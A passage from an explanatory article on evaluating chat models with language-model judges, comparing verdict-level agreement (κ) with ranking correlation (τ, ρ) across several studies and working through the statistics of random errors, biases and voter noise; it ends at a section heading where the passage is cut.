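A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues made an early estimate by having 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six systems' responses to 80 questions. Two people judging the same pair of responses gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded. Correcting for chance agreement of 33% and 50% gives κ values of roughly 0.45 and 0.62.

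GPT-4's verdicts matched people's 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without, slightly more often than people's verdicts matched each other. This is possible because people disagree among themselves. If 80% of people prefer response A, two people picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while a judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. The rate at which people agree is therefore a useful reference point, but a judge can exceed it.

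Some of the human verdicts were also not very firm. When someone disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. People found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. The explanations may have included something people had missed, or they may only have been persuasive.

The six systems in this study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, so many of the choices were easy. When the two systems were similar in quality, GPT-4's verdicts matched people's only about 70% of the time, even with ties excluded.

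Human agreement also depends on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators compared answers with a reference answer and marked each as wrong, partly right or right. The average κ between two annotators was 0.801. On a common scale, κ values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but a κ of 0.5 would be disappointing on this task and respectable for open-ended requests, where readers can reasonably want different things.

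Han and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of low agreement with high correlation. A judge that consistently scores answers 0.3 points too low might have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores but a κ of only 0.45. If the bias is the same for every system, it doesn't change the ranking.

### Five judges on the same 4,000 battles

Most comparisons with Arena use one set of responses for the judge and another for the voters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoid this by giving judges the same battles that Arena users had voted on. They took 4,000 battles between nine systems, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs, from a public release of Arena data collected between April and July 2025. More than a third of the requests are in languages other than English.

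Five judges from three companies compared the responses in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts again counted as ties. Han and Kim then fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts.

The study was preregistered, which means that Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before they requested the verdicts. Their first hypothesis turned the usual claim about judges into numbers: the median κ would be below 0.6, and the median τ would nevertheless be above 0.8. These are the results:

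| Judge | κ | τ | ρ | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.302 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 | 14.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.266 | 0.889 | 0.967 | 2 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.217 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.202 | 0.667 | 0.783 | 6 | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.052 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 15 | 22.1% |
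| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 | 0.900 | 4 | not given |

The first part of the hypothesis held easily, with a median κ of 0.217. The second part failed because the median τ was 0.667. Leaving out Luna raised the median to 0.778, which was still too low.

Flash-Lite and Haiku fit the usual claim. Their κ is low, partly because Han and Kim excluded battles that users called ties, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. If users chose left and right about equally often, Flash-Lite matched roughly 70% of votes when it picked a winner. Its ranking differs from the human one on only two of the 36 pairs of systems. By the same estimate, Luna matched about 54% of votes, barely better than chance, and it put 15 pairs in the wrong order.

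The two measures rank these five judges in almost the same order, since judges with a higher κ have an equal or higher τ. But the size of κ is a poor predictor of the size of τ. Between Sonnet and Haiku, κ rises by only 0.05, while the number of pairs in the wrong order falls from six to two.

Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's larger models, agree with voters less than the cheaper Haiku does. Han and Kim point out that this shows Haiku's preferences are closer to those of Arena's users, not that its verdicts are more correct. Larger models might, for instance, give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

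### Which systems the judges favour

Han and Kim also measured whether judges favour particular companies. For each company's systems, they subtracted the average human score from the average judge score, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than humans did, even though OpenAI developed Luna. Opus and Sonnet scored Anthropic's systems 0.101 and 0.072 higher, while Haiku scored them 0.104 lower. Flash-Lite scored Google's systems 0.155 higher.

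These differences affect the rankings. Arena users put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. The three Anthropic systems are the bottom three in the human ranking, so a judge that favours them moves them above some of the others.

Haiku and Flash-Lite deviate from the voters in the opposite direction. Both favor the Google and OpenAI systems, which fill the top four places, more than voters do, and favor Anthropic's less. This widens the gaps in the human ranking without changing the order much. It also makes Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google hard to interpret, because a judge with no company bias could produce the same pattern by picking the stronger system more consistently than individual voters do. That explanation doesn't work for Opus, Sonnet or Luna, whose preference for Anthropic's systems goes against the human ranking.

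### Checking one judge with another

Without human votes, the obvious way to check a judge is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs of systems where the human votes had a statistically significant winner. For each judge, they counted how many of its significant results matched the winner in the human votes.

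On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions were right in this sense, compared with 90% of those that two judges shared. This supported the second hypothesis, that replication helps, but nearly all the benefit came from catching Luna's mistakes:

| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached, of 23 | Matching the human winner |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
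| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree made the results no more reliable, because both were wrong about the same pair. Pairing either of them with Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion, and the rest were slightly less reliable than with Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Someone without human votes couldn't tell which of these situations they were in. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that people would agree too. This is also true of single verdicts. In a study by Arena's own team, cited by Han and Kim, voters sided with a unanimous panel of twelve judges only 60.6% of the time.

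A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.778, lower than that of the best single judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite.

### More verdicts and shared disagreements

Collecting more verdicts from the same judge is another possible remedy. To find out how many a judge needs, Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems where people preferred one system in at least 60% of battles, and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles for each pair. They looked for the smallest sample size at which at least 95% of the samples had the same winner as the full set of human votes.

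Human votes needed 50 or more battles on eight of these pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles on 22 of the 23 pairs, so their verdicts were less noisy than single human votes. On the remaining pair, neither judge reached the human result at any sample size.

Sonnet's verdicts failed to settle on the human winner for six pairs, Opus's for eight and Luna's for 16. On such a pair, the judge's verdicts either favor the wrong system overall or split too evenly between the two. If they favor the wrong system, more verdicts only make the wrong answer look more certain. Han and Kim had predicted that a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as human votes, and this held for every judge except Luna. The prediction was about the median pair, so it could hold for Opus even though Opus failed on about a third of the pairs.

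The fourth hypothesis was that judges would disagree with the voter on the same battles more often than they would by chance. All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of those all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been about 3.5%.

The judges may share a bias, but the voter may also have made an unusual choice. Each battle has only one vote, so if that user preferred a response most people would consider worse, every good judge would disagree with the vote. Han and Kim can't separate the two explanations, but they note that when the votes are added up for each pair of systems, which averages out much of the noise in single votes, the three judges share only one wrong conclusion in 23.

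### How much weight the study can bear

Nine systems is a small sample for a rank correlation. Han and Kim simulated judges that had the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but made their mistakes at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the range the simulated judges produced. The τ values alone therefore can't show whether a judge consistently favors certain systems, although the comparison by company suggests that several do.

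Much also depends on Luna, which ran with reasoning turned off. Han and Kim say they can't tell whether the model or this setting caused its poor results. According to their list of settings, Haiku also ran with reasoning turned off and was among the best judges, so the setting alone can't be enough to make a judge fail. It could still have hurt Luna more than Haiku.

Han and Kim disclose two departures from their preregistered plan, both made after they had seen the results of the three Anthropic judges. They dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because they hadn't opened an account with a company that could host it. They also changed how the majority vote treats ties and missing verdicts, which doesn't affect any of the hypotheses. Dropping the judge matters more, because with only five judges, one more could have moved the median τ, and it would have been a fourth judge in the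 replication test. Han and Kim used only one prompt for all five judges. Ties and "both bad" votes were excluded, so the remaining votes come from users who had a clear preference.

### Forty-eight judges and 63 systems

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested far more judges and systems. They used the responses of 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and scored them with 48 judge set-ups. Eight of these were reward models, which output a number for how good a response is and are mainly used for training chat models. The other 40 came from giving ten language models four different judging tasks:

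- Give the response a score from 0 to 100.
- Choose one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".
- Answer whether this is a good response. The score is the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
- Compare the response with that of Arena-Hard's GPT-4 baseline on a five-point scale.

This produced about 1.5 million scores. Gera and colleagues turned each judge's scores into four rankings, by mean, median, win rate and Bradley–Terry strength, and compared them with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. The best judge was Qwen2.5-72B, using the five labels and ranking by win rate, with a τ of 0.83. GPT-4o and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters both reached 0.82.

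The wording of the task mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Asking for a score or a label worked better than asking for a comparison with GPT-4, except when GPT-4o was the judge. The comparison may have done worse partly because it used a five-point scale. Gao and colleagues also tried such a scale, and it usually did worse than asking which response is better. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, ρ was 0.90 for the simple question and 0.50 for the five-point scale.

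Gera and colleagues' results also show that Han and Kim's threshold, a median τ above 0.8 with one prompt chosen in advance, was demanding. In *JuStRank*, they tested 18 different models, including reward models, and only eight reached a τ of 0.80 even with the best task and ranking method for each. The median was a little below 0.79, so these judges would also have narrowly failed Han and Kim's test.

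To see whether judges that give good verdicts also produce good rankings, Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses. They plotted the judges that appear in both benchmarks, without giving a correlation, and found that those that did better on RewardBench did not always produce better rankings. They note that their prompts for the language models differed slightly from RewardBench's, and that some newer reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench because developers aim for high scores on it. The two benchmarks also use different responses, so part of the difference may come from the responses rather than from ranking.

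Good and bad rankers differed in decisiveness and bias. Decisiveness is how far a judge exaggerates the gap between a strong and a weak system. Where people preferred one system in about 80% of battles, for example, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues measured bias by how unevenly a judge over- or underrated systems after correcting for decisiveness. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55 with τ), and more biased judges tended to rank them worse (−0.56).

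An accuracy figure for single verdicts counts a judge's mistakes but doesn't show which systems they helped. A judge could be right about nearly all responses and still rank one system far too high if most of its few mistakes favour that system.

### The same verdicts before and after averaging

Gao and colleagues remove the problem of different responses. They rank 12 judges, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 7B, in three ways:

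1. Each judge ranks 18 systems, and the judges with the highest correlation with Arena come first. This is how benchmarks such as Arena-Hard choose a judge.
2. Each judge compares pairs of responses that people have also compared, and the judges with the highest accuracy come first.
3. Each judge again compares responses that people have compared, but both the human verdicts and the judge's are turned into rankings of systems. The judges whose rankings are closest to the human one come first.

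The third method needs human verdicts together with the responses and the names of the systems that wrote them. Arena's data at the time didn't include the responses, so Gao and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which has human verdicts on responses from 22 systems. This let them apply the second and third methods to the same data. In the first and third methods, judges chose the better response, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a ranking.

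Gao and colleagues found that the second and third methods put the judges in substantially different orders, even though the systems, requests, responses and human verdicts were identical. So the accuracy of a judge's verdicts doesn't determine how well it ranks systems. The third method agreed much better with the first, although those two used different systems and prompts. The order of the judges depended most on whether the verdicts had been combined into a ranking, presumably because combining them cancels only some kinds of mistake.

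This is stronger evidence than the comparison with RewardBench because only one thing changes, but it still rests on 12 judges. Most of the open models among them were small, and Gao and colleagues caution that larger ones may behave differently.

The choice of single verdicts also matters. Gao and colleagues used two parts of LLMBar, another set of response pairs with human verdicts. One part has responses from real systems, and the other has responses written to mislead a judge. The order of judges on the first part was closer to their order as rankers of systems. It is valuable for a judge to resist misleading responses, but ordinary systems may rarely produce them.

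The first method gives a more stable order of judges. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were the top three with both AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's prompts. Gao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two orders, although the ranks in their table give about 0.90. Qwen2.5-72B, the best judge in *JuStRank*, came eighth with one set of prompts and fourth with the other.

### A high correlation still has to be measured

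These studies show that we can't infer from a judge's high accuracy on single verdicts that it ranks systems well, or from a good ranking that its single verdicts can be trusted. Flash-Lite, for example, has a ρ of 0.967 but a κ of 0.30, and anyone who saw only the ρ would probably guess a much higher κ.

A capable model does not necessarily produce a good ranking. In Gao and colleagues' test with Arena-Hard's prompts, ρ ranged from 0.28 for the weakest judge to 0.94 for GPT-4o, and most of the smaller open models did poorly. In Han and Kim's study, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached only 0.783, though both are far newer than GPT-4o. The two studies ranked different systems, so their figures are not directly comparable, and Gao and colleagues found that agreement drops sharply for systems close in strength.

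Even for one judge, agreement with experts can vary by field. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence and had a judge compare them. Experts and the judge both assessed 1,500 pairs, and the resulting rankings were very similar, with a τ of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.98. By field, however, τ ranged from 0.97 in financial analysis to 0.53 in biomedical science.

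## Why averaging can turn weak verdicts into an accurate ranking

When Flash-Lite picked a winner, it disagreed with about three in ten votes, yet it ranked nine systems almost exactly as the voters did. This is possible because a ranking is correct as long as the better system comes out ahead on average. That depends on both how many mistakes the judge makes and which systems those mistakes help.

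### Random errors shrink the gaps but keep the order

Suppose people prefer a system's response to the baseline's on a share w of the prompts, with no ties. The judge reverses the human verdict with probability e, no matter which system wrote the better response. The system then wins with the judge if people preferred it and the judge left their verdict alone, or if people preferred the baseline and the judge reversed them:

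judge's win rate = w × (1 − e) + (1 − w) × e

This can be rearranged as

judge's win rate = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (w − 0.5)

If a judge picks the wrong winner at random with probability e, its errors multiply the distance between a system's win rate and 50% by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.3, the multiplier is 0.4, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%, and 52% appears as 50.8%. The order of the systems stays the same for any e below 0.5. At 0.5 every system scores 50%, and above that the ranking reverses.

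Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from chance. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points. An expected score of 54% is 1.8 standard errors above 50%, so the judge would correctly rank the system ahead of the baseline about 96% of the time. An expected score of 50.8% is only 0.36 standard errors above 50%, so the judge would rank them correctly about 64% of the time. With 500 human votes, the ranking would almost always be correct for the larger gap and would be correct about 81% of the time for the smaller one.

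A judge with error rate e needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts to match the precision of human votes. This is 6.25 times as many for e = 0.3, 25 for e = 0.4 and 100 for e = 0.45. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a more general version of this result, in which the variance of a score corrected for the judge's errors grows with 1/J². J measures the judge's quality and equals 1 − 2e if errors in both directions are equally likely.

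A judge's errors count as random here if they don't favour particular systems, even if the judge repeats them whenever it sees the same battle. Han and Kim had their judges evaluate 500 of the battles three times. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict all three times on every battle, and Haiku did so on 94% of them. Running Flash-Lite again on the same battles would therefore only reproduce its mistakes, so new prompts are needed to average out the random ones.

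The calculation also assumes that e is the same for every system. Suppose system A truly beats the baseline 60% of the time and system B 56%, but the judge reverses 40% of the verdicts on A and only 20% of those on B. A then appears to win 52% of the time and B 53.6%. The order reverses because the judge is more accurate on B's responses, even though it isn't biased toward B.

A judge may also make one kind of error more often than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. A system that is right half the time then scores 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. At 75%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score is correct. The scores still rank the systems correctly, provided that each error rate is the same for every system.

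*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' error rates varied substantially between pairs of models. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, the confidence interval around the raw win rate never contained the true value. When GPT-5.2 judged the same model, the interval nearly always contained the true value, because the errors happened to offset each other.

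### More prompts don't remove a bias

Now suppose the judge also dislikes something about one system's style, and this costs the system five points. The system that people prefer 60% of the time, and that random errors had already pulled down to 54%, now appears at 49%. The table gives the chance that the judge correctly puts the system ahead of the baseline:

| True win rate and judge's errors | Expected score | 100 prompts | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
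|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, random only | 54% | 79% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 52%, random only | 50.8% | 56% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 60%, random plus five-point penalty | 49% | 42% | 33% | 8% | under 0.1% |

In the first two rows, a large enough benchmark gives the right answer. In the third, the right answer becomes less likely as the benchmark grows, and the confidence interval doesn't reflect this error because it only covers sampling error.

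Random errors also make it easier for the bias to reverse a ranking. With e = 0.3, a ten-point lead shrinks to four points, so a five-point penalty reverses it. A judge with no random errors would still have put the system ahead after the penalty, at 55%.

### When biases cancel

If a judge takes five points off every system's score, their order doesn't change, although they may all wrongly appear to lose to the baseline. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compare such a judge to a strict teacher who marks everyone down. They had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and compared human marks with those of eleven language models and two text-matching rules. The "contains" rule accepts a response if a reference answer appears anywhere in it, and "exact match" accepts it only if the whole response is a reference answer.

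They measured verdict-level agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's κ does. The contains rule had a π of 0.64, far below the 0.88 of Llama 3 70B, but ranked the models better, with a ρ of 0.99 against 0.93. Mistral 7B, a small model that was too lenient with all nine, had a π of 0.66 and a ρ of 0.98. (Each ρ is an average over five random selections of six models.) These are some of the scores, as the percentage of answers marked correct:

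| System | People | Contains | Exact match | Gemma 2B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 70.0 | 58.25 | 80.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.75 | 68.0 | 63.75 | 91.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.75 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 72.25 | 59.5 | 36.25 | 68.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 60.75 | 44.0 | 20.25 | 55.75 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 56.5 | 46.25 | 0.25 | 41.0 |

The contains rule scores every model at least ten points lower than humans do. Llama 2 13B leads Llama 2 70B Chat by only half a point in the human scores, and still leads under the rule because both lose 12.75 points. Mistral 7B Instruct leads Llama 2 13B Chat by 4.25 points in the human scores but loses 6.5 points more, so the two change places. In general, two systems keep their order if the difference between their biases is smaller than the gap between their human scores, however large the biases are.

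Exact match is strict too, but it lowers the scores of chat models far more because they tend to add words around the answer. It lowers one model's score by 12 points and another's by 56, and its ρ is only 0.67. Gemma 2B scores some models too high and others too low. Of the six systems in the table, it ranks Llama 2 70B first and GPT-4 Turbo third.

A bias cancels out of the ranking only if it affects all the systems equally. In Han and Kim's study, for example, every judge scored the Mistral and Alibaba systems lower than voters did, by between 0.03 and 0.19 on a scale where a win counts as 1. A panel of these judges would still rank those systems too low, even though its members agreed about them.

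*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes an extreme case from search engine research. Language models judged how relevant documents were to a query, and most agreed with human assessors about as well as in earlier studies. But they ranked every search system that used a language model above all the "oracle" systems, which should have come first.

Smaller differences in bias can also matter when systems are close. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges split their first-place rankings among three models on the MT-Bench questions. On another benchmark, MindEval, four of the five agreed on the entire order.

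### Why a biased metric can beat a small human sample

Human votes avoid the judge's biases, but a small sample of them is noisy. If people prefer a system 60% of the time, it wins a majority in about 85% of samples of 25 votes. If the earlier judge with e = 0.3 has a penalty of one point instead of five, the system's expected score is 53%, and 500 verdicts give the right order about 91% of the time. These verdicts are therefore more reliable than the 25 votes, even though the judge is biased and often wrong about single responses. With 100 votes, people would be right about 98% of the time, more often than the judge.

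Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, studied this trade-off in machine translation and text summarisation. They tested metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of the words. They didn't use chat models as judges. The translation data covered 261 systems and 1,324 system pairs, with more than a thousand human ratings for each system.

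Wei and Jia calculated how often each metric disagreed with human ratings about which of two systems was better, then split this error into three parts. Noise comes from the limited number of human ratings, variance comes from the limited number of translations the metric scored, and bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. BERTScore disagreed with the human ratings on 10.2% of pairs, and bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points of that. For BLEU, the figures were 14.1% and 12.7 points. A simulated repeat of the human evaluation disagreed with the original on 6.5% of pairs. They attribute all of this to sampling because they assume that people are unbiased.

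On this basis, BERTScore was as accurate as a human evaluation with 600 ratings per system, and a better choice than one with fewer. The result didn't hold for summarisation, where the best metrics disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs and nearly all of the error was bias.

Telling very similar systems apart takes an impractical number of human ratings. Detecting a one-point difference on the 100-point rating scale would take at least 10,000 ratings, even from an ideal annotator who always gives a sentence its average human score. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in the 2019 data were less than three points apart. BERTScore found a statistically significant difference in over half of the pairs for which human ratings did not. But a biased metric can be wrong even when its result is statistically significant, as in the third row of the penalty table, so BERTScore wasn't necessarily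 right about those pairs.

Wei and Jia's assumption that people are unbiased is partly a matter of definition, because they define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many ratings from the same kind of people. They note that professional linguists and crowdworkers score translations differently, and that changing the question raters are asked can change the ranking. A metric could therefore have a small bias relative to one group and a large bias relative to another.

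### From group averages to individual verdicts

Sociologists ran into a similar problem long before chat models existed. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among individuals with correlations between regional averages. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across 48 states, and 0.946 across the nine census divisions. Individuals born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619).

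Robinson explains that regional percentages depend only on totals, and many different arrangements of individuals produce the same totals. Win rates from a judge also depend only on totals. Suppose people and the judge each prefer a system's response on 60 of 100 prompts, so both give it a 60% win rate. They might agree on all 100 prompts, or they might agree on only 20, if the judge prefers all 40 responses that people rejected and 20 of the 60 that people preferred.

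Robinson also gives an equation that links the two levels. Rearranged, it reads

r = ηₓ × ηᵧ × r_g + √(1 − ηₓ²) × √(1 − ηᵧ²) × r_w

Here r is the correlation across all individuals, r_g the correlation between group averages and r_w the average correlation within groups. η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups.

To apply this to judges, let x be the judge's verdict and y the human one, with 1 for a win against the baseline and 0 for a loss, and let each system be a group. Assume that both sets of win rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance of the verdicts is 0.25, of which only 0.1² = 0.01 lies between systems, so η² is 0.04 for both and

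r = 0.04 × r_g + 0.96 × r_w

A judge whose win rates correlate perfectly with the human ones (r_g = 1), but that can't tell on which prompts a system does better (r_w = 0), would have an r of just 0.04, which in this example is also its Cohen's κ. For a more typical judge with an r of 0.40, r_g is 1 if r_w is 0.375, and 0 if r_w is 0.417. A tiny difference in how well the judge compares responses within each system can therefore mean the difference between a perfect ranking and a useless one. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the accuracy of a judge's verdicts didn't determine how well it ranked systems.

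The researchers Robinson criticised drew conclusions about individuals from group data because they had no other data. A developer who cites a ρ of 0.98 to defend a single verdict makes the same mistake, though one who only wants to rank systems does not.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of language models as wargame adjudicators, reports a similar case. Across 378 submissions, the average chance of success was 0.743 under a fixed set of rules and 0.745 under one set-up with Claude Opus 5. Comparing only the averages would miss that adjudicators changed the result of up to one submission in eight. A little over half of the changes made by adjudicators given full discretion were just the model's inconsistency between runs.

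### Mistakes about close pairs and distant pairs

So far, e has been the same for every comparison. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that it matters a great deal which comparisons the judge gets wrong. In the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by the difference in strength between the two items. If the strengths differ by 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, so an upset is hardly surprising. If they differ by 3, the stronger item wins 95% of the time, and an upset is, on this logarithmic scale, 30 times as strong a sign that something is wrong with the judge.

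This measures how surprising a mistake is, which isn't quite the same as how much it damages the ranking. If every item faces every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the order of their win totals, and each reversed verdict moves one win from one item to another. Mistakes about two nearly equal items go both ways and mostly cancel, but mistakes about a very unequal pair do more damage because they nearly always move wins from the stronger item to the weaker one. With e = 0.3, a true win rate of 52.5% falls only to 51%, but one of 95% falls to 68%.

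A small example makes the difference visible. Five systems play each other once, and people put them in the order P, Q, R, S, T. Two judges each agree with people on six of the ten pairs. One is wrong about all four pairs of neighbours, and the other is wrong whenever P or Q meets S or T:

| System | Wins according to people | Judge wrong about neighbours | Judge wrong about distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
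| P | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both judges have an accuracy of 60%. The judge that is wrong about every pair of neighbours produces two ties but no reversals, so its τ is 0.89. The other judge ranks S first and Q last, and its τ is −0.36.

Brocai and Becker's simulation does the same thing on a larger scale. They gave each simulated item a strength, generated human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model, and created judges that matched exactly 60% of those verdicts. The judges differed only in whether their mistakes fell on pairs close in strength or far apart. The correlation with the true ranking fell sharply as more of the mistakes fell on distant pairs. The effect was smaller when the judges agreed with people more often, because all of them then ranked the items well. It was also smaller when the judges chose at random on close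 pairs instead of actively disagreeing with people.

Brocai and Becker also tested six small judge models on two sets of school texts, one of 200 reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and one of 200 student essays marked from 1 to 6. Each judge compared texts in both orders, and its consistency was how often it chose the same text both times. Across the twelve combinations of judge and text set, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with the accuracy of the judge's ranking. The correlation was 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs, neither statistically significant.

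On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma model, chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, and only 9% of the time on the closest quarter of pairs. Yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' ranking at ρ = 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4 nano's 0.69, though GPT-5.4 nano was consistent 78% of the time.

These results support the argument less directly than the simulation does, because they measure whether a judge agrees with itself. Brocai and Becker didn't test on the school texts whether agreement with single human verdicts predicts a good ranking. They also had only twelve data points, from six judges. The correlation between overall consistency and ranking accuracy works out from their table to about 0.37 for the reading passages but 0.83 for the essays, where consistency would have been quite a good guide. Consistency on distant pairs correlates more strongly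 with accuracy for both sets of texts, at 0.81 and 0.99.

School texts may also be easier to rank than chat models. A random selection of student essays includes some very good and very bad ones, so a judge can get most of the order right by noticing obvious differences. On a leaderboard of similar models, nearly all the pairs that readers care about are close. If two systems differ by 0.1 in strength, a judge with e = 0.3 and 500 prompts orders them correctly only about two thirds of the time. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more for such leaderboards, and say they used school texts because they knew of no suitable chat data in which the quality of each response was known.

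Two similar systems can still write very different responses to the same prompt, for instance if one solves a problem and the other doesn't. Brocai and Becker suggest that Arena-Hard's difficult prompts separate systems well partly because they produce a number of easy comparisons even between similar systems. Prompts too hard for any system would not help.

### Is the judge wrong, or the voter?

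All of these calculations treat the human verdict as correct, although some of the judge's apparent mistakes may really be unusual votes. Let v be the chance that a voter goes against the majority preference for a pair of responses, and let e now be the chance that the judge does. If the two are independent, the judge and the voter disagree with probability

e × (1 − v) + (1 − e) × v

Suppose the judge and individual voters disagree 30% of the time. If voters always side with the majority, the judge is wrong 30% of the time. If voters depart from the majority 20% of the time, the judge is wrong 17% of the time, and if they depart from it 30% of the time, the judge is never wrong. The same low κ is therefore consistent with a judge error rate anywhere from 0% to 30%.

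Voter noise can't fully explain how weak verdicts produce good rankings. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, individual annotators matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so the contains rule's low π reflects real mistakes, yet the rule still ranked the models almost perfectly. Open-ended requests leave more room for disagreement. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, which would imply a v of about 11% if v were the same for every pair. At that rate, a judge that disagrees with voters 30% of the time is wrong about a quarter of the time. Arena's voters may well be noisier, since the six systems in Zheng and colleagues' study were easy to tell apart.

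Han and Kim found that all three of their low-cost judges were less likely to disagree with the voter on the same comparison when the two systems were further apart in the human ranking. Voter noise could explain this, because people disagree more about closely matched systems. A bias shared by the judges could also explain it, if that bias decides their verdicts only when the responses are otherwise about equally good.

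Several votes on the same battle would separate the two explanations. If 20 people see the same request and the same two responses, and 19 prefer response A while the judge picks B, the judge disagrees with a clear majority. If they split 11 to 9, we learn very little from its choice of B. With only a single vote for A, the two cases look identical. We could also estimate v without the judge, from how often two voters agree on the same battle.

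Wei and Jia used repeated ratings of the same sentence to separate disagreement between raters from real differences in translation quality. They found that BERTScore was equivalent to 600 ordinary ratings per system but only 300 from the ideal annotator, which implies that about half the variance in the ratings came from the raters. For chat models, *AlpacaEval*'s project page lists 650 examples, each judged by four people. Four votes are too few to settle a single example, since four people drawn from an evenly divided population would all agree one time in eight. Across 650 examples, though, they are enough to estimate the average noise in the votes.

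Collecting repeated votes on each battle is an inefficient way to rank systems. If half the variance comes from the voters, ten votes on each of 550 battles give about the same precision as one vote on each of 1,000, but require more than five times as many votes. It would make more sense to collect repeated votes only for a small sample, to check the judge. Even then, some of the disagreement would reflect different needs rather than careless voting, because the first voter wrote the request and knows what they wanted, while the others have to guess.

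## How the choice of models affects the correlation

The choice of models can raise or lower ρ and τ without any change in the judge, because both count the pairs that almost any judge would order correctly. A list that runs from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 contains many such pairs. Lists of chat models range from very good to very bad, as did Brocai and Becker's school texts, which were easy to rank partly for that reason.

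### Easy pairs in a wide field

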